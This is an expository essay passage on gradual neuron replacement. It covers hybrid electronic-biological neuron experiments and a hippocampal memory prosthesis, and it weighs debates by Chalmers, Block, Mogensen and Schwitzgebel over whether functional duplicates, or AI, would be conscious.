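The device may not have had to resemble an AB neuron. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (2000) reports that regular pulses of negative current were enough to make an isolated LP neuron fire regularly, so perhaps a metronome could have restored the rhythm too. Unlike a metronome, though, the electronic neuron has equations that can behave chaotically, as Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003) point out in *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, and it still produced regular rhythms when connected to the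 living cells. The regularity came from the interaction, as it does among the lobster's own neurons.

### None, one or both

Pinto and colleagues then built a version with a fourth, even slower variable, which represented processes such as the movement of calcium inside the cell. They connected it to one PD neuron in a ganglion (a cluster of nerve cells) they had removed from a lobster and pinned in a dish of saline. The living AB neuron was still in place, so the device acted as an extra cell, not a replacement.

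The connection imitated a gap junction. It injected a current into one cell in proportion to the difference between the two cells' voltages, and the opposite current into the other. The experimenters could also reverse its sign, which never happens in nature. The laboratory had already connected two living neurons this way, and now also connected two electronic ones. Together, the three experiments come close to a replacement series for a pair of cells.

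| Artificial cells in the pair | Positive coupling | Negative coupling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Burst together | Burst in alternation |
| One | Burst together, but spikes do not match | Burst in alternation |
| Both | Burst together; spikes also match at some strengths | Burst in alternation |

The last row corresponds to the inside of Chalmers's silicon region, where chips connect only to other chips. The series is not perfectly controlled, because the living PD neuron in the middle row also had its natural connections to the other PD neuron and to AB.

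To compare the living pair with the electronic pair, the team first filtered out the spikes, leaving only the slow waves x₁ and x₂ that underlie the bursts. They then calculated

σ = (standard deviation of x₁ − x₂) ÷ (standard deviation of x₁).

The measure is 0 if the two waves are identical and 2 if they are mirror images. For both pairs it jumped sharply as the coupling changed from positive to negative, and Pinto and colleagues describe the two curves as in excellent qualitative agreement. But because the measure removes the spikes, it can't detect a mistimed one. A mistimed spike may not matter much to a stomach muscle, which needs a burst at roughly the right moment, but it would matter a great deal in the hearing pathway.

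The team also had to adjust the device to match the living neuron, because neurons from the same ganglion can produce considerably different voltage patterns. They added an amplifier that stretched, shrank or shifted the device's output to resemble the living neuron's. A surgeon using such devices would have to fit each one individually.

### Supplying a missing current

A technique called the dynamic clamp can replace something smaller than a neuron. Prinz, Abbott and Marder, in *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, explain that it lets a computer add an artificial ion channel or synapse to a living cell. An electrode measures the voltage V across the cell's membrane. The computer then works out what current the missing channel would have carried and injects it:

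I = g(E − V)

Here g is the channel's conductance, or how easily current passes through it, and E is the voltage toward which the channel pulls the cell. Suppose g is 10 nanosiemens and E is −80 millivolts. If the cell is at −50 millivolts, the computer injects −0.3 nanoamperes. If the voltage falls to −70, the current shrinks to −0.1. To imitate the channel, the computer has to recalculate the current thousands of times a second, because the injected current changes the voltage on which it depends.

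One example in the review is very close to a replacement experiment. In one neuron of the sea slug *Aplysia*, spikes are narrow at first and broaden as the cell keeps firing. When experimenters used drugs to block two kinds of potassium channel, the spikes were broad from the start. When the computer supplied the two missing currents, the spikes again began narrow and then broadened. Potassium ions were no longer crossing the membrane through those channels, but current from an electrode had the same effect on the shape of the spikes.

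The dynamic clamp can supply the current that a calcium channel would carry, but it ordinarily does not raise the amount of calcium inside the cell, where calcium also acts as a signal. Prinz, Abbott and Marder call this a limitation, but add that experimenters can sometimes use it to separate effects that depend on voltage from those that don't. Physiologists can therefore test, one process at a time, whether a replacement could leave out the chemistry. The artificial channels also all sit where the electrode is, usually in the cell body, so the technique can only approximate what happens far out in the dendrites.

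The same method can connect a living circuit to a simulated neuron. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues simulated an LP neuron with six kinds of conductance and linked it to a living PD neuron through artificial inhibitory synapses. They adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the living LP neuron, which was still in the circuit.

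They then increased only one of the model's conductances. The model fired more spikes in each burst. These spikes inhibited the PD neuron, so its next burst came later and the whole cycle became longer. In later experiments that Pinto and colleagues summarize, the group replaced an LP, PD or PY neuron (PY neurons are also followers) with a model and accurately reproduced many aspects of the rhythm.

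Similar circuits have included mammalian cells. In one from 2002, which Prinz, Abbott and Marder also describe, the only living cell came from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. An electronic circuit simulated a retinal cell, and a computer model simulated an inhibitory neuron. Together the three produced spindles, a type of rhythmic activity that occurs in sleep. Changing the strength of the inhibition changed how closely the living cell's spikes followed the signals from the artificial retinal cell.

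### A pressure cell that cannot feel pressure

Aliaga and colleagues replaced the output of the leech's P neuron, a sensory neuron that responds to pressure on the skin and excites another neuron, called AP. They built an electronic device with two variables and an artificial synapse, and connected it to the AP neuron. They then stimulated the P neuron and the device in turn with short trains of 7-millisecond pulses and recorded the AP neuron's response.

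Once they had adjusted the device, the AP neuron fired the same number of spikes at the same times in both cases. When they changed the AP neuron's voltage, its responses to the P neuron and to the device changed in similar ways. The second result is more informative, because almost any device could match a single response with enough adjustment, but one that still matches when conditions change must reproduce part of the rule that produces the response.

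The team did not try to reproduce the P neuron's voltages, because the artificial synapse could convert whatever the device put out. The device also did not detect pressure, but fired when the experimenters sent it a pulse, as the P neuron did in this test. The AP neuron responded the same way to both, although someone who thinks a P neuron is *for* sensing touch would say that the device lacked that function entirely.

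### What the engineers could choose

Pinto and colleagues ask how complicated a model neuron should be, and answer that it depends on "the neural function one wishes to represent". A defender of the assignment objection could cite this answer as clear support. The engineers wanted a rhythm, so they copied only the effects of the AB neuron that bear on it. The words "epilepsy" and "cured" are also evaluative, since they imply that a lobster's stomach ought to work.

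But the engineers did not choose how the circuits then behaved. When Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues raised one conductance, the cycle became longer without their deciding that it should. When Pinto and colleagues reversed the coupling, the living PD neuron and the device stopped bursting together and began to alternate. They would have alternated even if everyone in the laboratory had agreed to keep calling the device a working substitute.

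The results are also awkward for the difference objection if it holds that any difference at all would end the process. The electronic AB neuron had no membrane or metabolism and released no chemicals. Its successor's components were accurate only to within about 5 percent. If the process is the rhythm of two PD neurons, a part very different from the original preserved it.

An objector can reply that the experimenters had made this process easy to preserve. Isolating the PD neurons excluded most of the cells that the AB neuron normally signals. In the follow-up experiment, the team used a drug to block the chemical synapses from the rest of the circuit and cut the nerve that brings in activating signals from other ganglia. If the neighboring cells can respond only to current, the experiment cannot show that a replacement should have supplied something else. The experiments in which a model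 replaced an LP neuron partly address this objection, since that cell normally acts through chemical synapses. But even there, an electrode injected the current that the neurotransmitter would have caused, and the living cell received no neurotransmitter from the model.

Another problem is that the effects of a replacement can take hours to appear. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder added a model neuron that slowed the lobster's rhythm. The living neurons then sped up over some hours, a change that a recording of a few minutes would have missed, and this reversed after the experimenters disconnected the model. The result supports Godfrey-Smith's worry about differences that compound over time, but it also suggests that living circuits can partly make up for a poor replacement.

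In 1999 the San Diego team said their next step would be to replace the lobster's neurons one after another. That would be a much better test than replacing a single neuron, because errors could accumulate from one device to the next. It would also show whether a device adjusted to work with living neurons still works when its neighbors are devices too.

### Chips fitted to rat neurons

The lobster device copied a general pattern of bursting. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues aimed to copy the responses of particular mammalian cells. They designed analog circuits whose components behave like ion channels, and fitted the circuits' equations to recordings from rat neurons, some from the hippocampus and others from a region that controls breathing.

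The experimenters injected a varying current into a hippocampal cell and recorded its voltage. They found the model settings that best reproduced 940 milliseconds of the recording, then used them to predict the cell's voltage over the next 1,960 milliseconds. The model had six kinds of channel. It omitted two others because they lie mainly in the dendrites, and the experimenters injected current at the cell body. It also omitted a calcium-activated potassium channel because models that included it failed to predict the cell's behavior.

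Across 60 patterns of injected current, the predictions agreed with the recorded voltage by 94 to 97 percent, and the paper describes the responses as nearly identical. Agreement was lower on its other measure, the spike coincidence factor, which counts spikes that occur at nearly the same moment in the model and the cell, with a correction for chance. This factor was 29 percent and 43 percent in two examples from hippocampal cells.

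Both figures can be right, because a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. The first measure is

agreement = 1 − (root-mean-square error ÷ height of the voltage swings).

Imagine a cell that fires five spikes a second, each 1 millisecond long, and a chip that matches its voltage perfectly except that every spike comes at the wrong time. The two voltages differ for 10 milliseconds in each second, 5 when the cell spikes alone and 5 when the chip does. Even if they differ by the full height of a spike throughout, the agreement is

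1 − √(10 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9, or 90 percent.

So a chip could score 90 percent without getting one spike right. The second measure matters more for the surgeon's purposes, since distant neurons respond to spikes. The coincidence factor was much higher, 91 and 97 percent, when Abu-Hassan and colleagues fitted a simpler version of their model to a simulated neuron. Living cells are harder to copy than models of them, and they are also less consistent. To judge a score of 43 percent fairly, we would need to know how closely the rat neuron's own responses match when it receives the same current twice.

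These tests compared predictions with recordings, so no living neuron had to respond to the artificial one. Other groups have connected artificial neurons to living ones so that each could affect the other. Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023), in *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, joined an electronic neuron and living cells in slices of mouse hippocampus into a single circuit. Jung, Brauer and Abbas, in *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, used hardware that imitated the whole circuit that generates a lamprey's swimming rhythm, rather than a single neuron. When they connected it in both directions to a lamprey's spinal cord, the two settled into stable oscillations.

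Newer devices are physically more like neurons. Several use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a neuron made from a single memristor that recovers within 1 millisecond of firing and uses 10 femtojoules (10 millionths of a billionth of a joule) each time. In 2025 a group led by Joshua Yang at the University of Southern California made artificial neurons from diffusive memristors, in which moving ions switch the current on and off, somewhat as ions do in a living cell. That year Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used protein nanowires from bacteria to build artificial neurons that work at about 0.1 volts, close to the voltage of living neurons, and showed that they could respond to signals from living cells.

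A surgeon would welcome parts that use so little power and need no amplifier to connect to tissue. But a similar voltage does not guarantee a similar input-output rule. The lobster device restored a rhythm using ordinary electronic components, whereas neither of the 2025 devices has yet replaced a neuron in a working circuit.

### A prosthesis for memory

In people, the closest thing to the replacement scenario is a hippocampal memory prosthesis. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines it as a system that bypasses damaged parts of the hippocampus, with electrodes that record, a processor, and electrodes that stimulate. In a healthy hippocampus, a region called CA3 sends signals to one called CA1. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* explains that the prosthesis relies on a mathematical model of how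 firing in CA3 affects firing in CA1. The processor uses this model to compute a pattern of stimulation, whereas most brain stimulators deliver steady pulses.

Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the first human trial in 2018. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of the field, reports that performance on a memory task improved by about 35 percent in eight patients. In this type of task, a person sees an item and, after a delay, has to pick it out from among others. According to the review, nobody has established how far the effect extends to larger groups or other tasks. The review also notes that steady high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often worsens memory, so the pattern of stimulation seems to matter, not just the added current.

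Later trials have included patients with head injuries. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) studied memory for particular features and categories. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, work on such devices is still largely exploratory.

The prosthesis stimulates living tissue without replacing any cells, and it relies on the patient's own neurons for the rest of the process. Hampson's team was also trying to restore the function of the hippocampus, whereas the surgeon in the thought experiment is trying to copy the patient's neurons, faults included. A faithful replacement would leave the patient's memory exactly as good or bad as before, so a 35 percent improvement would be a sign that the copy was inaccurate.

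The trial does support the more limited claim that a model of how one group of neurons affects another can be accurate enough to help the patient. It provides much less evidence about experience. These patients, unlike a lobster's ganglion, could have described their experience, but the task measured correct choices, and a patient could make more of them whether or not they remembered what they had seen more vividly.

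## Does sameness of function secure sameness of experience?

Even after a perfect operation, the patient's right answers would not guarantee experience. If engineers solved every difficulty with timing, chemistry and plasticity, so that each chip did exactly what its neuron would have done, the patient would talk, remember and learn as before. Several philosophers think that the patient's experience could still disappear.

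### Searle's blind patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle asks readers to imagine that doctors are filling their failing brain with chips. If your experience shrinks while your behavior stays the same, you want to shout that you are going blind but hear your own voice report a red object. If your mind survives in a paralyzed body, you might hear the doctors agree that you have no mental life and discuss unplugging you. Searle uses these cases to argue that having a mind is different from behaving as if you had one. He doesn't predict which outcome would occur.

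Exact duplication rules out the paralysis, because if the patient can no longer move, some chip is failing to send a signal that the neuron it replaced would have sent.

It also makes the blind patient hard to understand because, as Chalmers replied, nothing in the brain's processing could correspond to the patient's horror. That result is especially odd for Searle, who thinks that brain processes cause all our thoughts.

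Searle's case is more plausible if the patient doesn't notice the loss. The patient then resembles Joe, who experiences tepid pink but sincerely judges that he is seeing bright red.

### Is anything wrong with Joe?

Chalmers objects that in such cases a person's judgments about their experience would no longer match the experience itself. He holds, as a regularity known from observation, that conscious beings can generally judge their experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. Joe would violate this regularity on a huge scale. Chalmers adds that no defect in Joe could excuse the error, because Joe's cognitive processes work as well as the original person's.

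Chalmers denies that Joe has a pathology, because Joe is a functional duplicate of a healthy person. Block disagrees, as Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. In Block's view, the processes Joe uses to find out about his own experience are misfiring completely, so it is natural to say that he has a pathology. Block also argues that Chalmers's reason begs the question, since it assumes that functional organization settles whether a mind is healthy.

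The distinction between causal role and proper function supports Block. Whether a part is faulty depends on its proper function. If introspection is for telling us about our experience, Joe's introspection fails at its purpose even though every component follows the same causal rule as before. The replacement argument holds the causal rules constant, but that doesn't guarantee that Joe's introspection still does what it is for.

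Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and ask whether an attentive, rational person could be wrong about nearly every experience at once. Some real patients come close. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why Joe is much harder to accept than these real patients. Chalmers answers that their capacity to form beliefs is damaged and Joe's is not, but Block can ask again what counts as damage. Mogensen still finds something intuitively bizarre about Joe and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

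A related objection concerns the evidence for Chalmers's regularity. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not experience continues. A vending machine that identifies coins by weight and width may never have made a mistake with real coins, but that record is no guide to its accuracy with metal discs made to match. Likewise, the good record of introspection comes entirely from living brains, so it is weak evidence about a brain whose new parts would produce the same judgments in any case.

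A functionalist can reply that this comparison makes experience too hard to detect. A disc is a coin because of where it was minted, which the machine can't detect. If experience also depends on something that doesn't affect our judgments, then none of us can tell by introspection that we have it. Block doesn't have to accept this. As a physicalist, he can say that in a living person the experience itself causes the judgment, whereas in Joe something else causes the same judgment. But then Joe can be as sure of his vivid colors as anyone is and still be wrong. Chalmers finds that consequence unacceptable, while Block and Schwitzgebel are willing to accept it.

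### Role and realizer

Block also has a positive reason for doubting that the chips would preserve experience, which he explained in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) and on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in January 2026. His reason depends on the difference between a role and its realizer. A role is an abstract pattern of what causes what, and a realizer is the mechanism that carries it out. Addition, for example, is a role that electronic circuits, relays or gears can realize.

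Every being we know to be conscious has both the relevant computations and the electrochemical mechanisms that perform them. Block says that to decide whether something unfamiliar is conscious, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, based on our computations or on the mechanisms beneath them. He sees no reason to prefer either and gives each a probability of 50 percent.

Block thinks nobody knows whether experience is more like reasoning or freezing. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a computer can simulate freezing without any liquid turning solid.

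The freezing example works better against a brain simulated on a computer than against the surgeon's chips, which make living cells fire. Suppose a technician replaces a freezer's compressor with a silent cooling device. The freezer still makes ice, because that depends on the compressor's role, but it no longer hums, because the hum depended on how the old compressor worked. The replacement argument succeeds if experience is like the ice and fails if it is like the hum. The comparison is imperfect because people in the room would notice that the hum had stopped, whereas the patient would report no change.

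Block suggests that the important mechanism might be electrochemical signalling, since signals in our brains are electrical within cells, chemical between them, and then electrical again. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest branch of the animal family tree, have an almost purely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of life. More complex animals evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, not from comb jellies. Block calls this a speculation and says that the evidence about which animals came first is in flux. Even if he is right about the history, chemical synapses may have succeeded because they are useful. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's article, says that he considers their contributions to inhibition and learning, and grants that electrical synapses can inhibit too. An exact duplicate would perform both inhibition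 and learning.

The same post also objects, more generally, that a realizer always fills some causal role of its own at a lower level. The dispute would then be about which level matters. Block replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computation. That may be true, but a process can have a causal role without being a computation.

Block's position makes the objection harder to avoid. He told Carroll that he cares about mechanisms and not about the substance they are made of, so neurons that used different ions might do just as well. If so, biology's contribution to the mind looks functional, at a finer grain than the one Chalmers uses, although Pelczar, contrasting Block with Cao, says that Block takes it to be non-functional. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to biological naturalism, the view that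 only the right kind of biological system can be conscious. It treats the view as compatible with functionalism and as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter.

Someone could avoid this result by tying experience to carbon's intrinsic nature rather than to anything carbon does. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this idea fits better with panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature, than with most biological views. Biologists have a simpler reason to consider carbon special, since it forms strong bonds and so makes a good building material.

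### A lookup table for each neuron

Block imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply to every possible remark in every possible hour-long conversation. A machine that looks up these replies would converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it clearly wouldn't be conscious. If he is right, sameness of function at the level of a whole person's inputs and outputs doesn't guarantee experience.

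However, the surgeon's chip only has to match one neuron's inputs and outputs, so the replacement argument allows it to be a small lookup table. If experience depends on what happens inside a head, why would it not also depend on what happens inside a cell?

A functionalist can answer that billions of small tables, connected as the neurons were, still form a network of interacting parts, and that one giant table does not. But suppose the surgeon then merges neighboring chips into larger and larger tables until a single table controls the body, without ever changing the patient's behavior. Chalmers can deny that his argument shows the final table is conscious, because merging the chips removes processing on which the patient's beliefs depend. The patient's judgments might therefore fade along with the experience, in which case the patient would never be in Joe's position of believing that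 faded experiences are vivid.

Pelczar uses a version of the dancing qualia argument to defend the more liberal view that experience depends only on how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever the wiring between them. Block looks below the neuron for what matters to experience, Chalmers looks at about the level of the neuron, and Pelczar looks only at the brain's inputs and outputs.

### Mogensen's borderline brain

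Block accepts that a conscious person might be deeply wrong about their own experience. Mogensen tries to resist the replacement argument without accepting this. He starts from a biological theory on which experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, in the way that water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Let E be the original person's vivid experience of the basketball game. His reply has four steps:

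1. E is a particular brain-wide pattern of brain activity, N, and any clearly different experience is a different brain-wide pattern of brain activity.
2. Exact chips keep the overall pattern the same, so N never gives way to a different pattern of brain activity.
3. As the chips multiply, it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity, because there is no sharp line between a brain and something else.
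4. So halfway along, it is indeterminate whether Joe has E, and it is determinate that he has no other experience.

Mogensen compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

| Stage of replacement | If experience fades | On Mogensen's account |
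|---|---|---|
| Few neurons replaced | Vivid experience | Definitely the original vivid experience |
| About half replaced | Dim, muffled experience | Indeterminate whether the original experience is present; definitely no other |
| Nearly all replaced | No experience | Definitely no experience |

On this account, Joe never mistakes a dim experience for a vivid one. Robot, at the end of the series, falsely judges that it is conscious, but everyone who denies organizational invariance already accepts that. Chalmers's regularity covers conscious beings, and Mogensen's series never includes someone who is definitely conscious and badly wrong about their experience. We also have not observed any uncontroversial borderline cases that could show how accurately such beings would judge their own experience.

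Mogensen also has to avoid a sudden loss of experience, and he can do so with a theory of vagueness that allows many acceptable cutoffs for applying a vague word. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable cutoff, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cutoffs for calling something a brain are spread evenly from 30 to 70 percent of neurons replaced. When the surgeon has replaced 40 percent, "Joe has E" is true on three-quarters of the cutoffs, and at 60 percent it is true on a quarter of them. We cannot truly say of any neuron that experience was present before the surgeon replaced it and absent afterward.

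Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find borderline experience impossible to conceive. They think experience can be faint but must be either present or absent, just as a light can be dim but must be either on or off. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to humans by tiny steps, so a sharp boundary between them would be very hard to believe. He adds that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so insisting that experience has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that experience isn't brain activity.

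### Fainter and fainter handwriting

The theory of vagueness has the awkward consequence that "replacing some neuron ends the experience" is true, even though we can't truly say this of any particular neuron. The sentence is true because some neuron falls on the line wherever we draw it. Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, and on their view replacing one particular neuron does end the experience.

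Mogensen also argues that a sudden loss would be less absurd than Chalmers thinks. He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the physical vehicle of an experience might decay while what the experience represents stays the same. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If introspection mainly reveals what an experience represents, Joe wouldn't notice the vehicle decaying, and he wouldn't be wrong about the colors he experiences.

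In the comparison, faint writing stops describing socks because eventually no mark is left on the page. In the replacement series, however, the chips still distinguish yellow from red as well as the neurons did. Mogensen allows that an unconscious vehicle with similar content might take over, but then the conscious content vanishes for a different reason than the sentence's content does, and the biological theory has to explain why it vanishes.

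Sebastián and Martínez (2024), whom Mogensen discusses, defend a sudden loss in another way. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, obeys the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L represents the number of active neurons on some scale. When L is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the settled level drops only to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only remaining steady level is 0, so the loss of one more neuron could extinguish a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to believe that vividness obeys such an equation. He also notes that H still passes through every level between 0.71 and 0. For however long that takes, the patient would be in Joe's position.

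### Replacing the visual cortex first

The order of replacement creates more difficulty for Mogensen. Suppose the surgeon starts by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information, and no others. If experience requires neurons, we might expect Joe to hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. He would still describe the uniforms, and he would be conscious without having noticed that he was blind.

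Mogensen avoids this by assuming that experience is holistic. On this assumption, the neurons that carry sound produce an experience of sound only as part of a brain-wide pattern that binds all the senses together. Joe therefore keeps or loses the experiences of hearing and sight together, since both depend on whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex differ from Joe because their brain-wide pattern contains no visual information, whereas chips still carry that information in his.

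This favors the surgeon if visual neurons are a small enough part of the brain that the whole still clearly counts as a brain after chips replace them. Joe would then have the original experience in full, including the bright red uniforms, and chips would underlie his visual experience. So Mogensen's version of the biological theory allows silicon to contribute to experience, provided that enough living tissue surrounds it.

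Holism is controversial, but Mogensen argues that Chalmers cannot easily reject it. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, partly because it explains why everything we experience at one moment belongs to a single overall experience. One might reject holism because of the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available to the processes that produce reports, so if Lamme is right, people can have experiences they can't report even when nothing is wrong with them. This would undermine Chalmers's claim about accurate judgment. Mogensen allows that there may be ways to reject holism without this result.

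He has shown that a biological theory can be consistent with everything in the replacement series, which is enough to block Chalmers's reductio, but he hasn't given a reason to believe the theory. If the chips do everything that neurons do, it remains puzzling why experience should depend on whether we can still call the result a brain.

### When only neurons will do

So far the chips have been exact duplicates. Organizational invariance can be true even if exact duplicates are impossible, because it is a conditional claim about duplicates. In the same way, it can be true that anyone who runs a mile in one minute deserves a medal, although nobody ever will. Mogensen points out that invariance could be true even if a conscious brain could be duplicated only with neurons, glia and the like. Searle, who thinks silicon could not duplicate the causal powers of neurons, could therefore accept the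 principle without accepting that any chip has ever contributed to a thought.

If duplicates were impossible, the invariance principle would also lose much of its support. Chalmers argues that if invariance were false, the laws of nature would have to make experience either vanish abruptly or fade while judgment stayed the same. But if those laws rule out a half-silicon duplicate, they need not determine what it would experience, and a critic could reject invariance without saying anything about Joe.

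In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel separates the replacement argument's premise that a functional equivalent of you could exist in a different material from its premise that such an equivalent would be conscious. He cites Cao, Block and Godfrey-Smith against the first premise, since they doubt that silicon could reproduce processes such as the diffusion of nitric oxide. He challenges the second by repeating that introspection would be untrustworthy while the neurons were being replaced.

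These objections don't fit together neatly. Schwitzgebel's doubt about introspection assumes that the chips perfectly mimic whatever introspection normally responds to. If no chip can do that, the patient's reports might change, and they might be some evidence about the patient's experience.

### Would a near-duplicate notice?

Suppose, then, that each chip is slightly inaccurate. If a patient says "the colors are going," it is because the chips' errors have altered the processes that lead to speech. If chips in the visual cortex respond too weakly to strong colors, the patient will probably report dull colors, and a functionalist would expect the colors to look dull. But if the chips respond almost perfectly to color and are only a millisecond late, there is no reason to expect a remark about color, even if the patient no longer experiences any. The functionalist predicts that the patient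 will say nothing because the colors look the same. Block and Schwitzgebel can also predict that the patient will say nothing, so the silence doesn't favor either side.

However, Chalmers's argument about Joe still works in an approximate form, because it doesn't require Joe to be an exact duplicate. A patient who answers every question 10 milliseconds late, judges that the uniforms are bright red and experiences tepid pink is as badly wrong about their experience as Joe is. Anyone who finds Joe implausible should find this patient implausible too. A defender of the argument can still conclude that experience stays roughly the same in brains whose chips behave much like the original neurons.

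The defender can't get from there to a wholly silicon brain just by adding up small changes. Suppose that replacing one neuron can change experience by at most a billionth of the distance between vivid experience and none. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the limit on the total change is

86,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 86 times that distance.

This limit would allow experience to vanish after the first billion replacements, when the surgeon had reached little more than 1 percent of the brain. The defender has to compare the finished brain directly with the original and show that the errors haven't added up to a large difference in organization. If they have, the patient's judgments may have changed too, and the argument about Joe no longer applies.

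### Aliens instead of duplicates

Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober developed an argument that experience doesn't require neurons, which Schwitzgebel thinks is better than the argument from duplicates. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so complex life has probably evolved in many places. Suppose that at least a thousand species, scattered across space and time, make long-term plans, use grammatical language and cooperate on projects that take years. They are unlikely to share the finest details of our biology. If only humans were conscious, we would be suspiciously special, as if we were at the exact center of the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel call the assumption that we are not special in this way the Copernican Principle of Consciousness.

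In one thought experiment, an outsider with a consciousness detector tests one species after another. If only humans passed, the outsider would conclude that something extraordinary was going on with humans.

It is less clear that we can reason like the outsider. If the outsider picks one of 1,000 species at random and finds it conscious, that result is 1,000 times as likely if all the species are conscious as it is if only one is. But we didn't pick humans at random. We started from our own experience, which only a conscious species can do, so we would have found ourselves conscious in either case. The argument therefore relies on the presumption that we are ordinary, not on this difference in likelihood. Many people will find that presumption reasonable, since nobody has identified anything about neurons that would make them the only suitable material.

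Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, and the aliens bear differently on each. According to the first, computers as we know them can't achieve some broad ability that consciousness requires. By broad abilities he means things like storing long-term memories, combining words grammatically or finding the edges of objects. According to the second, a computer might have all these abilities and still lack experience, because experience depends on finer processes that the computer doesn't have. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view, Searle as holding the second, and Block as exploring both.

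Someone who holds the first kind of view has to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it. If frogs are conscious, this means showing that no ordinary computer could ever match all of a frog's abilities. The impossibility of exact duplicates doesn't help much, because a silicon system that couldn't reproduce the spread of nitric oxide in anyone's brain might still remember, talk and catch flies.

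The aliens are mainly a problem for the second kind. If beings with very different chemistry are conscious, its supporters have to explain why some differences in material don't prevent consciousness while silicon's do. They also have to accept that two creatures could learn, plan, speak and cooperate equally well while only one of them had any experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this is possible but needs an argument, because we would expect consciousness to play some important part in a creature's psychology. This concern extends Chalmers's worry about Joe from a creature's judgments about itself to everything it can do.

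### What these authors conclude about computers

None of these critics concludes from the failure of the replacement argument that silicon can't support experience. Mogensen argues only that Chalmers hasn't established his conditional. Block remains undecided. Schwitzgebel rejects the replacement argument but also finds no compelling biological argument against conscious machines. He points out that the argument from aliens is also inconclusive, since evolution might always produce some feature that computer chips lack. He adds that Searle confined his doubts to computers of the standard twentieth-century type. Seth thinks consciousness is unlikely in AI as it is now developing, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

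*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists gradual replacement as one of several reasons respondents gave for thinking digital minds possible. Others were that there is no evidence that experience requires biology, and that it would be parochial to suppose that only non-digital materials could support it. But some respondents said that experience might need a biological substrate. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, calls this the "biological requirement" and argues that it is especially crucial to whether AI systems could be conscious, though he doesn't defend it. Refuting the replacement argument would remove one reason for rejecting the requirement, but anyone who accepts the requirement would still have to explain what living tissue contributes.
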